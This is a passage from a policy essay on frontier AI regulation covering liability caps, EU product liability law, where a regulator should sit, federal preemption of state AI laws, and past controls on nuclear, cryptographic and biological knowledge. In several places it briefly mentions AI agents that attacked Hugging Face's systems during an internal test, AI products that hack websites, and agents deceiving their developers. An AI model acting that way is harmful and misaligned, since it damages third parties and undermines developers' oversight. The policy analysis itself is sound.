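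The industry's liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims of a $100 billion accident would have no guarantee of receiving the remaining $84 billion or so. In exchange for this cap, plant owners give up most of their defenses after a serious accident, so victims need not prove fault. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis's *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

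The cap on reactor owners' liability is a subsidy, because they pay no premium for damage above it. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely the worst accidents are. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

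The Act clearly made reactors easier to build and victims easier to compensate, and it probably made reactors safer too. Trout notes that the nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. The insurers pool their cover, so a plant can't switch to a more lenient competitor. The shared layer also gives every owner a financial interest in how the others run their reactors. But federal regulation and INPO's peer reviews also applied to the same plants, and nobody has a good way to separate the effects.

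### Should AI developers get a cap?

Trout would copy much of this for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic incidents, nobody else could be sued for them, and the law would cap total liability well above what a developer could pay by itself. Weil rejects the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so its developer should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

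Trout's approach works better for the firm with $20 billion. A $70 billion cap with $50 billion of inspected insurance would make the safeguard worth $350 million to the firm, which would then buy the safeguard. Unlimited liability without insurance would not lead it to do so. But for a company as large as Google, the same cap would remove liability that the company could pay. Congress could require every developer to carry a minimum level of insurance and leave the developer's own assets exposed above that level, though insurers might then want a separate cap on what they owe.

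Raising the money would be hard. If six developers shared $50 billion of cover equally, each would have to promise more than $8 billion, over 50 times what the nuclear pool can charge for one reactor. The developers also use similar training methods, so one flaw could cause several disasters at once.

### What American law provides now

Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, believes developers are already responsible for what their systems do. In October, he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. He did not cite a statute or a court decision, and the law is less certain than he suggested.

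The leading product liability cases involve chatbots and their users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother sue Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Conway treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

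Someone hurt in an AI-assisted attack would have a harder case. A court may decide that the attacker's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm, unless the developer could have foreseen the crime. A safety framework that names this kind of misuse would be useful evidence that the crime was foreseeable. Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during an internal test and OpenAI had not sold it a defective product. Hugging Face would have to show negligence instead.

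### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains. A victim must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they can presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The new test for defects also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

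Companies can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defense could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose abilities often surprise their developers. Member states may opt out of it. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The Directive needs national laws to take effect between private parties, and many countries are late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December. Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, victims will generally have to rely on the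 old rules. Britain is considering a similar change, but the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, does not expect to report until late 2027.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a company whose servers an AI agent had attacked would have to prove fault under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made this easier by letting courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that the provider's fault had caused the damage. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, one of the Parliament's committees called the proposal premature and unnecessary. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and said it would consider a new proposal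 or another approach. A short law that only let courts order the disclosure of evidence would be a good replacement, because the developer usually holds the logs that show what its agents did.

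## Where the regulator sits: independence, staff and the division between national and state power

Courts can hear AI lawsuits with their existing judges, but reading incident reports, licensing verifiers and suspending models require a permanent office. Whoever controls that office's leadership and budget strongly influences how it uses those powers. Americans also disagree about whether such an office should be federal or state, because three states have passed frontier AI laws that many in Washington want to override.

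### Four places to put it

A unit inside an existing ministry is the quickest to set up. It can borrow staff and start work within months, and voters know which minister to blame if it fails. But the minister can tell it to be lenient with a favored company. An independent commission, whose members usually serve fixed terms, is harder for a minister to influence this way, although commissions tend to decide slowly and the industry can capture them too.

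The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favored existing sector regulators and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Using sector regulators makes sense for many products, since the FDA knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI agency would. But training a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any sector. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack involved no drug, aircraft or bank, so under a purely sectoral system no regulator would have had clear responsibility for it.

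The European Union chose a supranational office, which can supervise developers on behalf of many countries. This saves small countries from competing for the same few experts, but it puts the regulator further from voters.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and also make sure the plants were safe. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff a separate director, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both jobs.

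The conflict became public in the early 1970s. Reactors relied on emergency systems to flood the core with water if a pipe broke, but in small-scale tests the water had failed to reach the core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own experts questioned whether its cooling rules were adequate. The division that paid for safety research was also developing a new type of reactor, which competed with that research for the same money.

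Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The split didn't change the regulator's culture at once. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found the NRC too preoccupied with licensing new plants to give safety enough attention. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter kept the commission and strengthened its chair.

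More recent critics make the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety has little reason to approve anything. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The split was still an improvement, because a trade-off that one agency could settle privately is more likely to be argued in public when two agencies are involved.

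Some of today's AI offices both regulate and promote the industry, as the AEC did. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act and also supports European AI companies. The US Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would put its regulator, promotes American technology companies and decides which chips they may export. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the episode doesn't prove otherwise, but a regulator of OpenAI or Google in the same department would face similar suspicions.

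### Britain's embryo authority

Britain separated the moral decisions about embryo research from the daily work of regulating it. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing body in 1984, and Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 1990. The law bans keeping a research embryo alive beyond 14 days, and the HFEA can't license an exception. Within the law's limits, the HFEA decides whether to license individual projects, inspects laboratories and clinics, and can suspend or revoke a license.

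Health ministers appoint its members. Doctors and embryo researchers must be in the minority, and none of them can be chair or deputy chair. Fees from clinics cover most of the budget.

In 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan applied to the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to edit genes in human embryos to study early development. The HFEA approved the project in February 2016, but the law still barred anyone from implanting the embryos. Also in 2015, ministers wanted to allow a technique that uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. This went beyond the existing limits, so Parliament voted on it before the HFEA licensed a clinic in 2017.

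A frontier regulator could copy this division of work. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with only general guidance from officials. A board with a lay majority would have a better claim to make that judgment, and technical staff could advise it. The 14-day limit would be much harder to copy, because nobody has a measure of when a model becomes too dangerous that is as clear as a count of days.

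The HFEA's independence also has limits. In 2010 the government planned to abolish it and give its work to other bodies. It dropped the plan only in 2013, after a consultation.

### The offices that exist now

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Money | Technical staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Over 125 staff of all kinds in 2025, plus up to 60 outside scientists | Uses the Commission's enforcement powers |
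| UK AI Security Institute | Science ministry | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Over 100 | None |
| CAISI (United States) | Commerce Department | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | Small team | None |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Governor | State budget | No number set by SB 53 | Receives reports; the attorney general sues |
| New York office, from January 2027 | Head of the Department of Financial Services | Charges on large developers | Not yet known | Writes rules; the attorney general sues |
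| Super Intelligence Force (United States) | President | Not set by statute | Not set by statute | None under any statute |

Britain's institute has the strongest technical team of the national testing bodies, but it sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. The EU's AI Office has legal powers and its own scientific panel. The panel's members must be independent of AI developers, though the Commission selects them.

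CAISI is less secure than either, because no statute establishes it. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission without a vote in Congress, and a future Secretary could close it. Two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, left in the summer of 2026.

California has AI developers send their reports to an agency that mostly prepares for fires and earthquakes. That agency knows how to handle an emergency, but judging whether an AI agent deceived its developer takes different skills. New York's choice of a banking and insurance regulator looks better, since that department already supervises companies' internal controls.

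In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has experience running a regulator, as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. His current office also gives him access to intelligence about foreign attempts to steal models, which a civilian agency might struggle to get. But intelligence agencies use frontier models themselves and do much of their work in secret. The Force could reasonably coordinate a response to a foreign attack, but it is a poor place for a permanent regulator because companies and the public need to be able to challenge a regulator's decisions.

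### An office created in one line

The June draft would have made CAISI a permanent part of the Commerce Department and authorized $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows. The sponsors dropped all of this from the FRONTIER Act, which does not mention CAISI. The bill provides for its new regulator only in a definition, under which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "shall be appointed by the Secretary."

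This official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing rules for verifiers, and the criteria for when a changed model needs a new report. Secure systems for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks would have to be set up by the same deadline. The bill authorizes no money for this work and grants no special power to hire staff. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

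The Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries, but it would have no vote on this one. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could not make final decisions unless a Senate-confirmed official could review them. The bill leaves unclear whether the Secretary can overrule the Under Secretary, so a developer could challenge the Under Secretary's decisions on similar grounds. The challenge would probably fail if the Secretary can dismiss the Under Secretary at will, but requiring Senate confirmation would remove the doubt.

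A separate bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give the existing testing center a legal basis and $20 million a year. The center could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which is still under $300,000. It would have no regulatory power, and its legal authority would end after five years.

Some rough numbers show what these budgets could buy. Suppose that half the money goes on computing and outside contracts, and each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including overheads:

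$20 million × 50% ÷ $400,000 = 25 specialists

$100 million × 50% ÷ $400,000 = 125 specialists

The smaller team could test a few models well, but it couldn't also license verifiers, read their reports every six months and review every incident. The larger one would be about the size of Britain's institute, which has no regulatory duties.

When a company gives the center information, the Science Committee's bill also bars any government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. That would encourage companies to cooperate. But if Congress passed both bills and the center found a dangerous flaw in a model, the Under Secretary would have to prove the flaw again from other evidence. A better rule would protect routine test results but make an exception for evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

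Congress should restore the funding and hiring powers from the June draft and require a Senate vote. Fees on very large developers could pay for much of the work, as fees on reactor owners pay for most of the NRC's. Congress should set the total so the regulator doesn't have to negotiate its budget with the companies it supervises.

### What a president can do to a commission

Until 2026, the United States usually guarded regulators against political interference by setting them up as independent commissions. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Congress gave many other agencies similar protection.

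The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court treated all three as executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice.

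A commission for frontier AI would almost certainly do at least one of those things, so a president could dismiss members who refused to punish a disfavored company. In a separate case that day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack.

The Court did not fully define executive power. An AI accident board that only investigated and made recommendations, as the NTSB mostly does for aircraft, would have a better chance of protecting its members from dismissal. This is another reason to separate investigation from enforcement, though how courts would rule is uncertain.

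Congress still has some ways to restrain the president. The Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for decisions. Suppose a five-member AI commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes to restrict a model. The president could dismiss the two members of the other party, but the remaining three couldn't then restrict any model.

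This rule would protect companies from abuse, but a president who wanted no regulation could leave the public unprotected by not filling seats. Congress should therefore require the extra votes only for orders against a particular company, and let career staff keep receiving reports and inspecting verifiers without a quorum. A commission designed this way would still be better than a single Under Secretary, because several people would have to agree to a restriction and any who disagreed could publish their reasons.

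### A floor or a ceiling for the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, either approach would displace California's 15-day limit. A state could keep a 24-hour limit under a floor but not under a ceiling.

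Supporters of a ceiling say that conflicting rules would slow companies down. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, as wanting "one national framework so we can avoid a patchwork". The argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state frontier laws are so alike. But more states may legislate, and a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each one. The strictest state could therefore in effect set the rules for the whole country, even though voters in other states have no say in its legislature.

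The case for a federal floor, which states can exceed, rests mainly on Congress's record. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR that she also dislikes a patchwork of state laws, but wants states to keep their powers until a strong federal law exists. States can also try out rules that Congress later copies, as happened with most of the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties.

### What section 9 would displace

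Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. "New" could mean any duty beyond those in federal law, or only duties that states create after the bill passes, in which case California's existing law would survive. The sponsors clearly intend the first meaning, because the summary from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Congress should state that meaning in the text rather than leave it to a judge.

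The table assumes the sponsors' reading and compares it with the floor that Trahan outlined in November.

| State rule | Section 9 as introduced | A federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day limit for incident reports | Displaced | Displaced as weaker |
| An invented 24-hour limit | Displaced | Survives |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
| A state power to shut down a dangerous model | Probably survives | Probably survives |
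| Ordinary negligence lawsuits | Survive | Survive |

On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither power falls within section 9's three areas, and the exclusivity rule for emergency orders binds only federal officials. The bill could therefore displace California's rules on publishing a safety plan but leave the state free to shut down a model. Developers could still argue that a state shutdown conflicts with the purpose of the federal law, and the courts might agree.

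Section 9 would also preempt some state rules without putting a federal duty in their place. The incident-reporting clause covers any "AI model", and its definition of a developer has no size threshold. A state could not require a small company to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights, even if the model was trained with well under 10^26 operations and the company had no federal duties. Congress could fix this by limiting preemption to companies that the federal rules cover.

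Section 9 creates another gap because it has no delayed start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, it would displace the state duties that day. The Under Secretary would have until the end of June to create a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would not have to publish federal frameworks until January 2028. In the worst case, a developer could go six months with no working duty to report a loss of control to anyone. Each state duty should stay in force until its federal replacement is operating.

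### The sunset in the June draft

The June draft's preemption was broader than section 9 but temporary. Hendrix explains that it covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models and left states free to regulate what happens once a model is in use. The preemption and the federal transparency and auditing rules would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

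An expiry date would require Congress to review the law's results before renewing it, which is useful in a field that changes so quickly. But if the federal duties and the preemption of state law expired together, there could be a gap in which the federal rules were gone and the states were only starting to rebuild theirs. It would be safer to let only the preemption expire. Industry would then have a reason to ask Congress to renew it, and Congress could ask for better rules in return.

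### State attorneys general as enforcers

States would keep a role under the FRONTIER Act because attorneys general who opted in could sue developers for breaking it. They could enforce the law even if the Justice Department had no interest in doing so, and would add staff that the new federal office lacks.

The U.S. House bill, however, gives the federal government priority. A state normally has to notify the U.S. Attorney General before it sues, and the Attorney General can join the case. If the Attorney General has already sued the same developer over the same violation, the state can't file its own suit until the federal case ends. If the state sued first and the Attorney General then sues, the state's case is paused until the federal one ends.

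A state case can resume if the federal one is dismissed without a binding result. But if the Justice Department reached a weak settlement that the court treated as binding, the state probably couldn't resume its case. An administration could use such a settlement to protect a company it favored. Congress could prevent this by giving states the right to object to a settlement and requiring a judge to find that the settlement serves the public.

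States may take more interest in enforcement in 2027. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and many of the party's candidates for state office had promised to address technology issues.

### Pressure on the states without a statute

The administration has also tried to stop state AI laws without going through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created the Justice Department's task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program.

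An executive order alone can't override a state law. The president can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a court must still find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The president also needs authority from Congress to attach new conditions to federal grants. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to challenge the order in court.

On 1 July 2026, two days after the *Slaughter* decision, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado had by then replaced that act with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may not have been the only cause, but Colorado's example shows that a state can weaken its law without losing in court. A federal statute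 with clear limits would be better even for states that dislike preemption, because they would know which laws they could defend.

### The rival House plans of November 2026

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn section 9 into a floor. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published their own outline, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is writing a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and told reporters that he would reject a federal ceiling.

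Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Baker Botts, it would make the Commerce Department the only federal agency able to stop a dangerous model, and the department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to do so. Anthropic would benefit from a single regulator with limited powers, but requiring a judge's order is still a good idea, because after *Slaughter* a president can dismiss a commissioner who refuses to restrict a company, but not a federal judge.

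A federal floor would require a way to decide which state laws are "more protective", which won't always be obvious. A state might require an audit every six months but let the developer choose the auditor, while federal law requires one a year from an auditor chosen at random. Federal medical privacy law already works as a floor, and under it state and federal law are compared provision by provision, not as a whole. The same approach would suit frontier AI, with courts making the final decision. If the Under Secretary made that decision instead, an administration hostile to state laws could declare them weaker.

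The bills also differ on which department should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft name Commerce, Lieu's shutdown bill names Homeland Security, and Sanders and Casar want a new department. Committee politics may make agreement harder. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

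### Europe's single supervisor

Congress is divided over how much power states should have to regulate AI, a question the European Union has already settled for its own members. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission may supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI. They can ask the Commission to act on a general-purpose model, but they can't fine its developer under the rules for those models. Member states generally can't add their own restrictions on AI development unless the Act allows it.

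This gives developers one supervisor and one set of rules for 27 countries. It also avoids a weakness of EU privacy law, under which Ireland's regulator handles most of the biggest cases because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Other national regulators have often complained that the Irish regulator acts too slowly.

The drawback is that Europe has no second enforcer. If the Commission went easy on a developer to avoid a trade dispute with Washington, France could protest or perhaps sue the Commission, but French regulators couldn't take over the case. In the United States, California was able to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without federal permission. Europe could keep its common rules and add a similar safeguard by requiring the Commission to answer a national authority's request within a fixed time and publish its reasons if it refuses.

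## When governments tried to control the knowledge itself: atomic secrets, cryptography and biology

Wherever Congress puts a frontier AI regulator, it will have to decide what that regulator may restrict. Officials could try to control ideas, such as a new training method, or physical things, such as chips. They could also limit who may work with either. The United States has tried all three with nuclear weapons, encryption and dangerous germs.

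### Secret from the moment of creation

Physicists began nuclear secrecy themselves. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others held back several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, as Mark and Scher recount.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this voluntary silence with law. Its new category, Restricted Data, covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and on using that material to generate power. Unlike most government secrets, which become secret when an official classifies them, Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, until the government released it. In principle, a physicist with no government job who worked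 out a bomb design from library books could break the law by telling a friend. Congress loosened the Act in 1954 so that companies could build power stations, but kept this "born secret" rule for weapons.

In 1979 Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, used public sources and interviews to write an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. But he reasoned that he could later lift a ban that proved mistaken, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

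The ban lasted six months. During that time, a researcher for the defense found bomb reports on the open shelves of the government's library at Los Alamos, where they had been placed because of a classification error. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

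Secrecy had failed much earlier against its main target, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets bomb designs, and they tested their first bomb in 1949. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they lacked fissile material. Producing that material had taken most of the Manhattan Project's budget, and international inspectors now track it in most countries.

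Mark and Scher note that nine countries have nuclear weapons but that there are no widely publicized reports of any other group having one. They think secrecy may have helped indirectly. The scarcity of fissile material is a better explanation, since the basic ideas have been public for decades. Secrecy matters more for detailed designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took plans for uranium centrifuges from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Those tested engineering drawings probably saved each buyer years of work, which Morland's article could not have done.

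### Encryption on the munitions list

Until the 1990s, American law put encryption software on the same export list as weapons. Sending it abroad required a license from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA, whose job includes reading foreign communications. Posting a program's source code on the internet could count as exporting it.

Governments could control knowledge of encryption only while they knew much more about it than anybody else. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if someone was listening. The next year an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break the export rules, but researchers kept publishing. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then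 dropped the case. Because the export rules treated printed books more leniently than disks, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and readers abroad could scan the pages back into a computer.

Companies had more to lose, so they mostly obeyed. Many sold foreign customers a weaker product with a 40-bit key, while Americans could buy one with 128 bits:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 possible keys

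2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys

In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the 40-bit version of Netscape's browser. He used about 120 computers to try possible keys for eight days. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years.

Foreign companies could sell stronger encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing business. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, also sued the government with some success (the next section discusses the rulings). In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export most retail products after a single technical review, and let people publish source code after notifying the government.

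The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, which would have helped the NSA for some years. They were meant to keep foreign communications readable, but they still left Americans exposed 15 years after the government gave them up. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

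### From Asilomar to the bird flu papers

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying a harmful gene might escape and infect people, so in 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of them, with stricter precautions for riskier work. For some experiments, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The participants considered accidents but set aside deliberate misuse.

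The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines controlled how scientists did experiments but left them free to publish. A biosafety committee at each institution reviewed the work, and a university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. Private laboratories could ignore them unless a local law said otherwise. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed such a law in 1977 after a panel of residents who were not scientists spent months questioning experts from Harvard and MIT. No disaster followed, and NIH relaxed the rules as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

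During the Cold War, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and some wanted to restrict unclassified research. In 1985 President Reagan instead signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a more general policy on scientific openness. The directive keeps federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. Officials therefore have to decide early, because classifying results that colleagues have already seen achieves little.

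Two papers on bird flu tested this policy in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. NIH had funded both projects as unclassified research, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

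In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them, but the government never set up a workable system. After seeing revised papers, the board changed its mind in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his final manuscript to *Science*, and granted it. Both papers were published by the end of June.

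After that, American policy concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund, a point at which officials can still prevent the dangerous result from existing.

### Pathogen research rules in 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets the current rules. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment. Work that merely has the potential for such an outcome can receive funding if a single federal review body finds that it falls outside this definition. The target for that review is 90 days. Researchers who discover that their work may have met the definition must stop at once and report it within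 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose their grants for up to five years.

Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of germs and types of experiment, but this one can apply to any biological agent. Institutions will have to distinguish a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome from the potential for one, a distinction that Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) calls critical. Some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that others think the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, reads the policy as a ban on work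 like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026).

One part of the policy gave agencies until 17 November to send institutions their guidance, though another part gives them until mid-January 2027. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

The policy largely leaves decisions about publication to journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review. But it tells institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, without defining such information. This fits poorly with NSDD-189, because a cautious university lawyer might hold back unclassified results that no official has asked to restrict. Computer work is mostly exempt. A scientist may not use federal money to make a dangerous virus, but may use software to design one unless a country,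 institution or person of concern is involved.

Privately funded laboratories are the main gap. The policy only encourages those that receive no federal money to follow it, and according to its text, stopping all such research would require a new statute. Separate laws do require private laboratories that hold certain listed germs and toxins to register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who have access.

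NIH is also replacing its 1976 guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft it released in August would cover all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. An NIH comparison table (2026) shows that the rules would remain a condition of funding.

In November the White House added a control on materials. From October 2027, people with federal life sciences grants must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The suppliers must check customers' identities and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) for dangerous sequences. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. The policy again leaves out private buyers, although two bills in Congress would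 cover all suppliers.

| Case | What the government controlled | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Ideas, designs, fissile material and staff | Atomic Energy Commission, later the Energy Department; international inspectors | Basic ideas spread; material stayed scarce |
| Encryption | Software and source code | State Department, then Commerce, with NSA advice | Strong programs spread; many exported products were weak |
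| Gene splicing from 1976 | Funded experiments and containment | NIH and local committees | Research continued openly; NIH relaxed the rules |
| Bird flu papers | Details in two papers, by request | Advisory board and journals | Full publication within months |
| Pathogens in 2026 | Grants, listed germs, staff and, from 2027, DNA orders | Federal agencies and institutions | Too early to judge |

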